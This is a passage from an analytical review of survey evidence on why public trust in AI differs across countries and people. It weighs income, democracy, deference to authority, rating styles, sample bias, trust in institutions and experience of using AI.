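Japanese respondents were 0.65 points more optimistic about AI than UK respondents. In Pickering and colleagues' models, each additional point of optimism goes with 0.22 points more trust in AI in Japan and 0.37 in the UK, so optimism would explain 0.14 to 0.24 points of the gap in trust between the two countries, leaving most of it unexplained.

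Gillespie and colleagues, who began their fieldwork in the same month, found the reverse. In their survey, 28% of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI systems, ranking Japan 46th of 47 countries, ahead of only Finland. The UK ranked 26th, with 42%. Average scores out of seven were 3.5 in Japan and 3.9 in the UK.

In the first survey, the two countries fit substitution, since people in Japan trust other people less and AI more than people in the UK do. In the second, they fit spill-over, since people in the UK trust both other people and AI more. A researcher comparing only these two countries could have reached either conclusion, depending on the survey.

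Pickering and colleagues asked a single question about how much people trust "artificial intelligence", while Gillespie and colleagues asked seven questions about relying on AI output and sharing information with AI systems. A Japanese respondent could think well of AI in general and still not want to give it her personal data. The respondents also came from different commercial panels. Pickering and colleagues used Rakuten Insight in Japan and YouGov in the UK, and Gillespie and colleagues used Dynata in both countries.

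Even within Gillespie and colleagues' data, whether Japan or the UK ranks higher depends on the question. Japan scores lower than the UK on willingness to trust and, very slightly, on perceived trustworthiness (4.4 against 4.5). It scores slightly higher on acceptance of AI (2.8 against 2.7 out of five) and on the belief that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks (4.0 against 3.9 out of seven).

Korea's position also differs between surveys. *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024), the summary of a talk at Peking University's HSBC Business School, cites an international survey in which Japan and Korea were the least open to AI, while the United States and Australia were in the middle. In Gillespie and colleagues' averages, however, Korea (4.1) ranks above the United States (3.8) and Australia (3.6).

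Rankings of countries by trust in AI are therefore reliable only where the gaps are large. Nigeria, at 79%, would very likely rank above Finland, at 25%, in any survey. But about twenty of the 47 countries lie between 36% and 47%, and with some 1,000 respondents per country, chance alone can move each figure by three points either way. Rewording the question could move some figures much further.

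Random error in the measure of trust in AI would make the 38-country correlation look weaker than it is. Errors that vary with language, culture or income could make it look stronger or weaker, or produce a correlation where none exists.

### National income

The largest difference in Gillespie and colleagues' data is between richer and poorer countries. They followed the International Monetary Fund in classifying 17 of their countries as emerging economies and the rest as advanced. In the emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in the advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to see AI as trustworthy (69% versus 52%) and to accept its use at least moderately (84% versus 65%).

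National income could produce the 38-country correlation without any substitution. People in poorer countries may trust AI more because it offers them services they lack, and trust strangers less because the police and courts protect them less. Countries with low trust in people would then have high trust in AI, even if neither kind of trust affected the other.

When two variables are linked only through a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with that third variable. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper that reanalyses Gillespie and colleagues' country averages, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found that being an emerging economy explains 44% of the variance in trust in AI, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. For emerging status alone to produce the −0.346 correlation between trust in people and trust in AI, it would have to correlate with trust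 in people at about −0.52.

This is a strong requirement but a plausible one, since rich countries tend to score higher on the "most people" question, though China is the big exception. Even if the correlation were only −0.3, allowing for emerging status would reduce the 38-country figure from −0.35 to about −0.2, and 38 countries are too few to tell −0.2 from zero. (This assumes that the 0.66 also holds in the smaller group.) Anyone could check this quickly with the World Values Survey file and the table of country averages that Gillespie and colleagues published.

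But neither income nor general trust in people explains the difference between Norway and Finland. Both countries are rich and among the most trusting in the world, yet 54% of Norwegians and 25% of Finns were willing to trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Norwegians' AI training, their use of AI at work and their trust in the government's use of it may explain the difference. Willingness to trust AI also varies among emerging economies, from 41% in Poland to 79% in Nigeria.

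### Democracy

Kiss and Rosa-García asked whether the gap between emerging and advanced economies is partly about politics. For each of the 47 countries they took the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which combines 60 indicators into a score from 0 to 10, and estimated how trust in AI changes with each extra point. They then added other characteristics of the countries:

| Other characteristics in the model | Change in trust in AI (1–7 scale) per point of democracy |
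|---|---|
| None | −0.179 |
| Gender, age, education and national income per person | −0.093 |
| AI knowledge, skill and training | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.044 |

People in more democratic countries trust AI less. Without controls, a five-point difference on the democracy index, roughly that between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, is associated with 0.9 points less trust in AI. With all the controls, the association shrinks to 0.2 points and is no longer statistically significant. The associations with acceptance of AI and with its perceived trustworthiness remain significant throughout.

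Adding democracy to the model also reduced emerging economies' lead in trust from 0.638 points to 0.350. With every control included, the lead fell to 0.124, which is not statistically significant.

AI could have weakened democracy, which would reverse cause and effect. To check this, Kiss and Rosa-García replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those from 2017, before the AI boom, and found much the same pattern. The negative link also remained when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

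Kiss and Rosa-García offer three ideas from earlier research about why democracy might lower trust in AI. People in less democratic countries may get used to opaque decisions and ask for fewer explanations. They may also have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend the institutions they live under and extend this tolerance to opaque systems.

However, the full model has 11 predictors for only 47 countries, so some of the estimates could change a lot if a few countries dropped out. Controlling for AI literacy may also remove some of what the model is supposed to explain. People who trust AI are more likely to use it and learn about it, so literacy may be partly a result of trust. Kiss and Rosa-García stress that their results are correlations across countries and do not establish causes.

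They also cite a study of eight European countries that found a weaker result. Respondents in flawed democracies had a more positive general attitude to AI than those in full democracies, but the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI solutions.

### Respect for authority

The second of these ideas, deference, has some support. Power distance is psychologists' term for the degree to which people accept that some have more power than others. *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* describes a neural network trained to predict a country's trust in AI from 554 values held by 153,828 individuals. The predictions correlated with the actual figures at 0.88, and respect for authority, a main component of power distance, was the most useful predictor.

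The figure of 0.88 should be interpreted cautiously because there are far fewer countries than the 554 values. With that much information, a network could learn to recognise a respondent's country and return that country's score. The figure is evidence that it learned more than this only if the test used countries the network had never seen.

Four follow-up studies, some of them experiments, confirmed that higher power distance goes with greater trust in AI and support for it. This follow-up work matters more because experiments, unlike comparisons of countries, can show whether a change in attitudes to authority changes trust in AI.

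Power distance, like substitution, could explain a negative correlation between general trust and trust in AI if countries where people defer to authority also tend to be those where people distrust strangers. But a person who trusts AI out of deference sees it as an authority, whereas one who substitutes uses it to avoid untrustworthy human authorities.

### Expected benefits

People may also trust AI more where they expect more benefit from it. In emerging economies, 90% of respondents expected benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced ones. Among respondents with experience of the type of AI they were asked about, 82% in emerging economies and 65% in advanced ones had experienced or observed benefits. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI fills gaps in poorer countries, for instance where there are few doctors.

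The country averages in their appendix allow a direct test. Across the 47 countries, expected benefits and trust in AI correlate at 0.74, which is the strongest link of any characteristic considered so far:

| Characteristic of the country | Correlation with trust in AI | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in people | −0.35 | 38 |
| Emerging economy | 0.66 | 47 |
| Democracy score | −0.69 | 47 |
| Expected benefits of AI | 0.74 | 47 |

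The comparison overstates how closely expected benefits are related to trust in AI, because the same respondents answered both sets of questions in one sitting, and a generally favourable view of AI raises both answers. Democracy scores and income classes come from outside the survey, so they avoid this bias. Even so, expected benefits, democracy scores and income classes are each about twice as strongly correlated with trust in AI as trust in people is.

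People in emerging economies seem to be more positive about AI across the board, which weakens one apparent piece of evidence for substitution. Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people in emerging economies reported 'increased fairness' as a benefit, for example where AI reduces human bias, compared with 43% in advanced economies. This difference, one of the largest in the list of benefits, is what we would expect if people in emerging economies valued machines as an alternative to biased officials. However, the differences were almost as large for enhanced creativity (80% against 59%) and better outcomes for people (84% against 64%), which have little to do with distrust of officials.

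### Rating styles

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If respondents in one country tend to give high ratings, they will appear to trust AI more than they do.

Questions about risks offer a rough check on whether people give high marks out of habit, because those who do will rate both the benefits and the risks of AI highly. Some people do seem to have this habit. Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have average scores of 3.9 out of five for benefits and 3.7 or 3.8 for risks, among the highest on both. Japan is low on both, at 3.1.

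But the countries that trust AI most don't fit this pattern. Nigeria scores 4.1 for benefits and 3.2 for risks, and Egypt scores 3.9 and 3.2. Across all 47 countries, trust in AI correlates with perceived risk at about −0.3. If high scores mainly reflected a tendency to give high ratings on every question, this correlation would be positive. Rating styles therefore can't explain why Nigeria and Egypt are near the top, though they may well affect the positions of Japan and the Latin American countries.

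In Pickering and colleagues' survey, the opposite habit, staying near the middle of the scale, may have raised Japan's score for trust in AI. On all eight questions with seven-point scales in their table of averages, the Japanese answers were less spread out than the British ones, by about 14% on average. The Japanese average was also closer to the midpoint of 4 on every question except trust in people. Both countries' averages for trust in AI were below 4, so a habit of choosing the middle would push the Japanese average up.

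The effect seems limited. If we move the British answers towards 4 by the same 14%, the British average for trust in AI rises from 2.48 to 2.70, and the gap with Japan shrinks from 0.93 to 0.71, about three quarters of its original size.

### Who answers online surveys

Gillespie and colleagues' samples from emerging economies were far from representative. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria, compared with 31% in Germany. The samples from China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population, and only 32% of respondents in the United Arab Emirates were women. Since graduates trust AI more than non-graduates do, these samples will exaggerate trust in emerging economies.

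Gillespie and colleagues checked whether this explained their results by controlling for age and education, and the differences between countries remained. These controls adjust for differences among the people who joined the panel, but they can't account for the views of people the survey never reached. A Nigerian without a degree who regularly fills in online questionnaires may be quite unlike one who has no internet access.

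The people the survey missed probably account for some of the gap but not all of it. Suppose the panels represent half the adults in emerging economies, and 57% of that half trust AI. For the true average to be 39%, the same as in advanced economies, only 21% of the other half could trust AI, which is less than in Finland. If the panels represent only a third of adults, 30% of the remaining two thirds would have to trust AI, which is close to Japan's figure. This is possible but would be surprising.

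The bias causes a further problem for the 38-country correlation. The World Values Survey aims to cover all adults and mostly interviews them in person, so in poorer countries the study paired the whole population's trust in people with well-educated internet users' trust in AI. If those users also trust strangers more than their compatriots do, as educated people often do, the groups that express high trust in AI distrust people less than the figures suggest.

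### What would separate the explanations

Rating styles and panel bias probably distort the size of the differences between countries, but neither is likely to have produced all of them. Income, democracy, respect for authority and expected benefits all remain plausible explanations, but they overlap so much that they are hard to separate with data from 47 countries. Contextual substitution is also possible, but it has the least support of the five because it rests on the weakest correlation, which each of the others could also produce.

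A better analysis would start with a single survey that asks the same people about trust in others and trust in AI. It would then split each person's trust in others into two parts: the average for the country, and how far the person is above or below that average. In simplified form:

trust in AI = constant + w × (own trust in people − country average) + b × (country average) + characteristics of the person and the country + error

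Here w measures the link between general trust and trust in AI across individuals, and b measures that link across countries. Spill-over at the individual level means that w is positive, as it was in Japan and the UK. Contextual substitution means that b is negative even when the model includes national income, democracy and the other rival explanations. A regression that doesn't separate the two levels mixes w and b into a single number that measures neither link.

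Gillespie and colleagues' questionnaire has no question on trust in strangers, but adding one to the next round would make this analysis possible. The analysis would still need more countries, because researchers often look for at least ten cases per predictor, which would allow only four or five country characteristics in a sample of 47. Gallup's 2026 World Poll includes AI questions in more than 140 countries, so it could support about three times as many characteristics.

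To account for differences in rating style, researchers can have everyone rate the same invented examples, such as a translation program that makes one mistake in every hundred sentences. If people in one country rate it two points higher than people in another, researchers can attribute the gap to how the two groups use the scale and adjust their other answers to match.

To test whether people choose AI because human alternatives are unreliable, researchers need to compare uses of AI. Adding countries or improving the scales would not be enough. If AI substitutes for people who are not trusted, low trust in people should matter most where AI replaces a human who could be corrupt or biased, and little where it replaces nobody. Gillespie and colleagues already have suitable data, because they asked different respondents about different uses. If people in low-trust countries turn to machines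 to escape favouritism, they should be especially keen on AI in hiring compared with generative AI, which people mostly use to write or make things for themselves. If they are equally enthusiastic about every use, income or expected benefits would be the better explanation.

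## Trust in the companies and governments behind AI

Hardly anyone can check whether software that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants works well, but many people have an opinion of the hospital or employer that uses it, the company that built it and the government that regulates it. According to the institutional spill-over account, people who cannot judge an AI system judge these institutions instead. Trust in AI correlates much more strongly with trust in institutions than with trust in strangers, though part of the strength of that correlation comes from how researchers worded their questions.

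### How trust transfers from an institution to a system

Researchers use the term "trust transfer" for extending trust in an institution to the AI it uses or regulates. Suppose a hospital offers a woman a scan that software will read. She can't inspect the software or see enough scans to learn how often it is wrong. But she knows that the hospital chose it and that a regulator allowed it onto the market, and she already has a view of both from earlier treatment, the news or her politics. She trusts the hospital not to buy bad software and the regulator not to permit it, so she agrees to the scan.

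This reasoning can fail. She may not know who made or approved the software, or she may think well of the hospital but doubt that anyone there understands the product. If she knows a lot about such software, she can judge it herself and needs the hospital's reputation less. Trust transfer should therefore be strongest among people who know little about a system and believe that the institution controls it.

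Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, connect trust in institutions to the diffusion of innovations, Everett Rogers's theory of how new products and ideas spread. In that theory, uncertainty is the most important factor when an innovation is new, and people can reduce it by learning about the innovation. Rice and Wu argue that people can also reduce it indirectly, by trusting institutions that help them interpret the innovation. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, cite some evidence for this from a Chinese study, in which trust in the government reduced people's reluctance to use chatbots for public services.

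### The Melbourne and KPMG model

The best-known evidence comes from the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, who used structural equation modelling. This method combines the answers to several related questions into one underlying score, which removes some of the random error in each answer. It then estimates how strongly the scores are related along paths the researchers chose in advance. The strength of each path is given in standard deviations, like the effects for Japan and the UK, and a larger number means a stronger link.

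Using 46,524 people's answers, Gillespie and colleagues estimated four paths to trust in AI:

- Institutions, 0.62. This score combines the belief that current laws and rules make AI use safe with confidence in universities, health institutions, big technology companies, other businesses and the government to develop and use AI in the public's interest.
- Expected benefits, 0.23.
- AI literacy, 0.11. This covers how well people think they understand and can use AI, whether they know that common products contain it, and whether they have had any training.
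- Perceived risks, −0.08.

The four together explain 79% of the variance in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes. The path from trust to acceptance of AI is 0.43, so the institutional score has an indirect path to acceptance of 0.62 × 0.43, or 0.27. Adding its direct path of 0.17 gives a total of 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.32 for expected benefits. Institutions matter nearly three times as much as benefits for trust, but less than one and a half times as much for acceptance.

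The country averages that Gillespie and colleagues published show a similar pattern. Across the 47 countries, average trust in AI has a correlation of 0.91 with the average rating of current AI safeguards and 0.74 with expected benefits. The gap between emerging and advanced economies does not fully explain the correlation with safeguards, which is still 0.73 among the 30 advanced economies.

The model merges all these bodies into one score, so it cannot show whose reputation matters most. People do distinguish between them. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, and 58% had the same confidence in their government. In emerging economies, the figures were 84% and 65%. Universities and health institutions ranked highest in both groups.

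### Are the questions too close to the answer?

A path coefficient of 0.62 means less if the two scores it links measure nearly the same thing. The confidence questions cover each body's ability and will "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". Someone who thinks AI is useless or dangerous can hardly express high confidence that a technology company will use it for the public good, however much she admires the company, so her answer about the company also reflects her opinion of AI.

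The questions about safeguards are even closer to the trust score. Respondents rated whether current laws are enough to make AI use safe. The model's trust score covers both willingness to rely on AI and perceived trustworthiness, which includes an item on whether AI applications "are safe and secure to use". Anyone who believes that AI is safe will tend to agree with both the item about laws and the item about safety.

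Most respondents also cannot have been judging the law itself. Gillespie and colleagues report that 83% were not aware of any laws, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% considered current safeguards adequate. At least a quarter must therefore have approved of the safeguards without knowing of any rules. They were probably expressing a general feeling that things are under control, which is hard to distinguish from trust in AI.

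The 79% is also less impressive than it looks. If the four scores were unrelated, the variance they explain would be the sum of the squared paths, 0.62² + 0.23² + 0.11² + 0.08², or 46%. The other 33 points come from overlap between the scores, since people with confidence in institutions also tend to expect benefits from AI and to feel that they understand it. A general liking for AI, or a habit of giving high marks, would produce this kind of overlap if it affected the whole questionnaire.

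Because each person answered all the questions in one sitting, the influence could also run the other way. Someone who finds a chatbot useful may conclude that the companies and the government are handling AI well. A model with the influence reversed could fit the data equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which direction is right. Gillespie and colleagues call the four scores "drivers" of trust but warn in their appendix against inferring causes from the data.

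Institutions have a much narrower lead in a smaller model. Ashour, Alazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, surveyed 1,023 people aged 18 to 35 between January and April 2026. Their trust questions covered only how reliable and dependable AI systems are. They also measured social influence, meaning the effect of peers and online discussion on people's views of AI.

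| Path to trust in AI | 47 countries, 2024–25 | Egypt, Kuwait and the UAE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Expected benefits or usefulness | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Social influence | not measured | 0.11 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.11 |

Before adjustment for the other scores, institutional confidence, literacy and usefulness correlated with trust almost equally, at 0.65, 0.64 and 0.63. The narrower lead may come from separating the trust questions from questions about laws and safety. It may also come from the sample, because 73% of these young people used AI often or very often, and trust transfer should matter less to people who know the systems well. The two surveys differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

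Ashour and colleagues also tested whether one general attitude could have produced all the answers. A model with a single underlying score for all 34 questions fitted far worse than one with seven separate scores, so a general liking for AI can't explain everything, though it could still explain a part. They also caution that where the state leads the introduction of AI, people may have confidence in institutions because the state governs well, or because they see little of what it does with their data.

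### Denmark and Romania

One way around the overlap is to measure trust in institutions with questions that don't mention AI. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, did this for two countries with very different levels of institutional trust. They took figures for Denmark and Romania from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, and set them beside Gillespie and colleagues' results:

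| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national government | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust the national parliament | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
| Have confidence in the government to develop and use AI (read from a chart) | about 71% | about 43% |
| Consider current AI laws and safeguards adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Willing to trust AI systems | 41% | 45% |
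| Trust in AI, from 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Danes lead Romanians by 28 to 45 points on trust in government, parliament and courts, but they trust AI no more than Romanians do, and perhaps slightly less. The Eurobarometer figures date from spring 2026, more than a year after the AI survey. Timing can't explain the result, though, because the Danish lead on trust in government was between 25 and 33 points in all four survey waves that Lucau and colleagues checked, from spring 2023 onwards.

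They explain the mismatch using Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's three grounds for trust, which are ability, benevolence and integrity. A person who trusts parliament believes mainly that its members are honest and mean well. Trust in AI also depends on whether the system works and on the intentions of those who build and regulate it. Many AI companies are abroad, so a Dane can trust Danish courts and still doubt that they have any power over a chatbot company in California. People may also judge safeguards by what they are used to, so Danes who expect a lot from regulators could rate the same rules as less adequate than Romanians would.

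Lucau and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI probably depends more on their confidence in how AI is governed than on their trust in the state as a whole. But of their two measures of that confidence, only the rating of safeguards is higher in Romania, where trust in AI is also higher. Confidence in the government's use of AI is higher in Denmark, as is trust in the state. The rating of safeguards is also the measure that overlaps most with trust in AI.

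The comparison also couldn't have detected spill-over as small as surveys find within countries. In Japan and the UK, one standard deviation more trust in the government goes with 0.17 to 0.19 standard deviations more trust in AI. If answers follow a bell curve, the gap between 59% and 31% is about 0.7 standard deviations, so Danes' greater trust in their government should raise their trust in AI by about 0.13 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and Lucau and colleagues treat differences of 0.2 or less as too small to interpret. Romania is also an emerging economy, and emerging economies as a group score about 0.6 points higher in these data, enough to hide an effect of 0.2.

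Even the finding that Romanians trust AI at least as much as Danes depends on the source. The Romanian panel contained more graduates than the Danish one (56% against 45%), and graduates trust AI more. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 86% of Danes had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, compared with 55% of Romanians, though that question was about attitudes rather than trust.

### General trust in institutions and views of AI

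Rice and Wu ran a broader test, also based on general questions, using telephone interviews that the American polling organisation Pew Research Center held with 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. Interviewers asked how much people trusted the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what is right for their country. The outcome was whether respondents thought AI had mostly been good or bad for society, so the study measured opinion of AI, not willingness to rely on it.

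Overall, 65% said that AI was good, ranging from 43% in France to 85% in India. People with more institutional trust were more likely to say so. Each additional point on the four-point trust scale multiplied the odds of answering "good" by 1.66, after adjustment for age, sex, education, religiousness, views of science and the respondent's economy. A typical difference in trust, about 0.6 points, corresponds to a rise in the chance of answering "good" from 65% to about 72%. When Rice and Wu analysed each of the 20 economies separately, the link was statistically significant in 17. The exceptions were India, Taiwan and South Korea, where large majorities said that AI was good.

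By the usual measure of effect size, institutional trust uniquely explained just over 1% of the variance, less than the belief that science benefits society (2%) or the economy in which people lived (5%). With every factor included, the model classified 70% of answers correctly, compared with about 66% for guessing "good" every time. The link with institutional trust was much weaker here than the path of 0.62. Some of the difference reflects the cruder yes-or-no outcome, but much of it probably arises because the trust questions didn't mention AI.

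Rice and Wu also found that, of the institutions they compared, trust in business leaders had the strongest link with opinion of AI, while trust in the military had none. Trust transfer predicts this, since businesses decide whether and how to put AI into their products and services, and people who trust them have a reason to think well of the result.

An earlier American survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), found no link between support for AI and trust in the organisations responsible for it, although studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had linked support for those technologies to trust in the scientists, companies and regulators behind them. In June 2018, YouGov asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop or manage AI in the public's interest. Half had at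 least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop it, and 44% in technology companies. More than four in ten had no confidence in Facebook, which had just been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal over leaked user data.

Zhang and Dafoe then tested whether this confidence predicted support for developing AI, measured on a scale from −2 to 2. The coefficients for companies, international bodies and the American government were all between −0.03 and 0.02, and none differed significantly from zero. They concluded that people who distrust institutions do not necessarily oppose AI.

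That conclusion was probably too strong. The analysis was exploratory, and Zhang and Dafoe used universities, non-profits and similar bodies as the reference group. Coefficients for the other groups would normally measure differences from that group, and the tables give no separate coefficient for trust in the reference group itself. If the coefficients work that way here, the near-zero figures mean that trust in companies predicted support no better or worse than trust in universities and similar bodies did. It would remain unclear whether trust in either mattered.

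Later surveys did find a link. Rice and Wu analysed 1,209 Americans whom Pew interviewed less than two years after the 2018 survey, and each extra point of institutional trust was associated with 1.71 times the odds of a favourable view of AI. Gillespie and colleagues asked about confidence in almost the same words as the 2018 survey, and found a correlation of 0.52 between the answers and acceptance of AI. Americans may also have had vaguer views of AI in 2018, when few knowingly used it, but no survey has followed the same people across those years.

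### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

If people judge an AI system by its maker, the same person should trust systems from different makers differently. Huang and colleagues tested this in China between February and April 2025. Their 405 respondents rated both DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company, and ChatGPT, which people in mainland China can use only by getting around restrictions. The study included only people who had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months.

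Huang and colleagues distinguished cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond that includes willingness to share one's feelings and ideas with it. On five-point scales, DeepSeek scored slightly higher than ChatGPT for cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50) and clearly higher for affective trust (3.44 against 3.18). They then estimated how the ratings varied with trust in the Chinese government:

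| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, lower institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, higher institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective trust, lower institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective trust, higher institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People with more trust in the government rated both chatbots higher, including ChatGPT, an American system that the government restricts. Trust transfer can't easily explain ChatGPT's higher ratings, which look more like the result of a trusting disposition or a habit of giving high ratings. Either would raise the ratings of both systems, so the change in DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT is better evidence of trust transfer. As institutional trust rises, that lead grows by 0.21 points for cognitive trust and 0.34 for affective trust. This comparison avoids much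 of the problem with the Melbourne and KPMG model, because a general liking for AI largely cancels out when the same person rates two systems.

Huang and colleagues propose that institutional trust affects how people interpret a system's origin as well as how much they trust the system. A user who trusts the government may see content filters as protection, while one who distrusts it may see a foreign model as more independent. The results support only the first claim. Users with lower institutional trust did not prefer ChatGPT and rated it about the same as the domestic model. But "lower" means one standard deviation below the average, or 2.9 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who actively distrust the government.

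The institutional questions also mix confidence in the officials who govern AI with confidence in the Party and the government generally, so it is unclear from the answers which of the two transfers to DeepSeek. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the Party, even anonymously. The two chatbots also differ in more than nationality. DeepSeek is easier to reach from China, and its users may find that it handles Chinese idiom better, but those advantages alone wouldn't explain why its lead grows with trust in the government.

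Researchers could separate the effect of a system's origin from that of its quality by giving everyone the same chatbot, telling half of them that a Chinese company made it and the other half that an American company did, and comparing how much the two groups trust it. If trust in the government predicted higher trust in the chatbot only among people told it was Chinese-made, the maker's identity would have to be the reason.

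## What using AI does to trust in it

The experience account holds that trust in AI rises or falls with the results people get or hear about. People who use AI more also trust it more in surveys, but probably in large part because trusting people are more willing to use it. In experiments, people given a chatbot came to think better of it, but the effect on their views of other AI was less consistent. Private use of generative AI in Denmark almost doubled in two years while trust stayed the same.

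### Frequent users trust AI more

In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, employees' trust in AI at work correlated at 0.46 with how often they used it and at 0.53 with how good their results had been. Both correlations are well above the 0.2 to 0.33 that Montag and colleagues found between trust in humans and trust in AI.

The experience account predicts the higher correlation for good results, since it ties trust to how well AI performs and not to use itself. But each employee rated both their trust and the results, and someone who already trusts AI may overlook a clumsy summary that a sceptic would count as a failure.

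Use and trust are also linked in surveys from other settings. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analyses a survey of American adults from August 2024. Users of generative AI expected more good from AI than non-users of similar age, education, income and politics, with about 1.7 times the odds of giving a more favourable answer. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 934 people in December 2025. People whose trust in generative AI was one standard deviation higher used AI 0.31 standard deviations more often and scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the range of purposes they used it for. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies from 62 countries, in which experience with technology was among the most consistent predictors of trust in AI.

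### Feeling connected and feeling capable

Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, studied which kinds of experience are associated with trust. In autumn 2024 they surveyed adults on six continents and analysed the answers of 11,259 who used at least one of ten smart technologies daily, from robot vacuum cleaners and smart watches to ChatGPT. Respondents rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7.

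The researchers took three measures of experience from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. Relatedness is a feeling of connection with other people, competence a feeling of being capable, and autonomy a feeling of acting by one's own choice. They also measured self-efficacy, here a person's confidence that she can learn to use new AI tools, and positive attitudes to AI. They then estimated a separate regression for each country, with these coefficients in standard deviations:

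| Predictor of trust in AI | Countries with a significant link, out of 12 | Range of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attitudes to AI | 12 | 0.21 to 0.41 |
| Relatedness | 12 | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| Self-efficacy | 9 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Autonomy | 4 (negative in South Africa) | −0.09 to 0.24 |
| Competence | 1 (South Africa) | −0.02 to 0.07 |

Cvetkovic and her co-authors conclude that using AI is a group phenomenon, in which people who feel they belong with other users feel safe and so come to trust the technology. Their measure of relatedness doesn't quite support this, because respondents said how far "new technologies" had helped them feel close to people who matter to them, and many must have been thinking of messaging apps and social media. Relatedness predicted trust in social media companies slightly better than trust in AI (average coefficients of 0.32 and 0.29). It seems to reflect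 a general warmth towards technology and its makers more than any experience of AI.

The wording of the questions may also have favoured relatedness. The researchers' example question for relatedness is a positive statement, while their examples for competence and autonomy are complaints, such as "Using the new technologies has made me feel insecure about my abilities". If respondents tended to agree with every statement, relatedness would look more important than it is, and competence less important. The regressions hold positive attitudes to AI constant, which should remove some of this distortion.

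The study is only a weak test of the experience account because it did not measure how well AI performed. Its competence measure covers the user's own ability, and a person can feel capable of using a chatbot and still find it useless. The sample also leaves out people who use none of these technologies daily, including some who tried AI and gave it up.

### Who chooses to use AI

None of these surveys shows that use creates trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to try it and keep using it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits with generative AI, models trust as leading to routine use, with a path coefficient of 0.64. A model in which use leads to trust could fit the same answers. Education, occupation and ease with computers may also raise both trust and use.

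Disappointed people also distort comparisons between users and non-users, because they stop using AI. Suppose 200 people all start with a trust of 4 on a seven-point scale, and half of them try a chatbot. Sixty get good answers, move up to 5 and keep using it. Forty get bad answers, move down to 3 and give up. In a survey a year later, users average 5, while non-users, including the forty who gave up, average 3.7. The gap is 1.3 points, though trying the chatbot raised trust by an average of only 0.2 points among those who tried it. Experience shaped the trust of everyone who tried it, consistent with the experience account, but the gap greatly exaggerates what would happen if the other hundred tried it too.

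Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, would be an extreme case of selection. Passengers are very likely to express more trust in self-driving cars than people who have never ridden in one, because few people ride in a car they consider dangerous. Comparing the two groups would therefore attribute to the ride trust that passengers already had. An operator could measure the effect of the ride by raffling free rides among people who have never taken one, then comparing the trust of winners and losers. The comparison would have to include winners who refuse to ride, because excluding them would reintroduce selection.

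### Denmark: more use, the same trust

Denmark's rapid uptake of AI suggests that use by itself does not create much trust. Elbrønd (2026), in *The use of AI is increasing*, reports on repeated surveys of Danes by the Digital Democracy Centre at the University of Southern Denmark (SDU). The share who had used generative AI privately rose from just under 33% in October 2023 to almost 62% in December 2025, and use at work rose from 24% to 56%. The centre's index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41, as Lucau and colleagues note, although its index of AI literacy rose to 0.56. Use has also grown elsewhere without a matching rise in trust, and in Gillespie and colleagues' repeated surveys trust fell between 2022 and 2024.

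Suppose that the trust index runs from 0 to 1 and that users score 0.15 higher than non-users. If using AI caused the whole gap, then 29 more users in every 100 people should have raised the average by roughly 0.04 (0.29 × 0.15), to about 0.45. Surveys of a thousand people each would normally detect a rise of that size.

Selection alone could produce a gap in trust between users and non-users while average trust stays flat. Suppose 100 Danes are ranked by trust from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest), and the most trusting start using AI first. When 33 of them use it, the users' average rank is 84 and the non-users' is 34. When 62 use it, the averages are 69.5 and 19.5. Both averages fall by 14.5 ranks, though nobody's trust has changed, because the new users were the most trusting non-users and are now the least trusting users. Figures for users alone could therefore be mistaken for growing disillusionment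 with AI.

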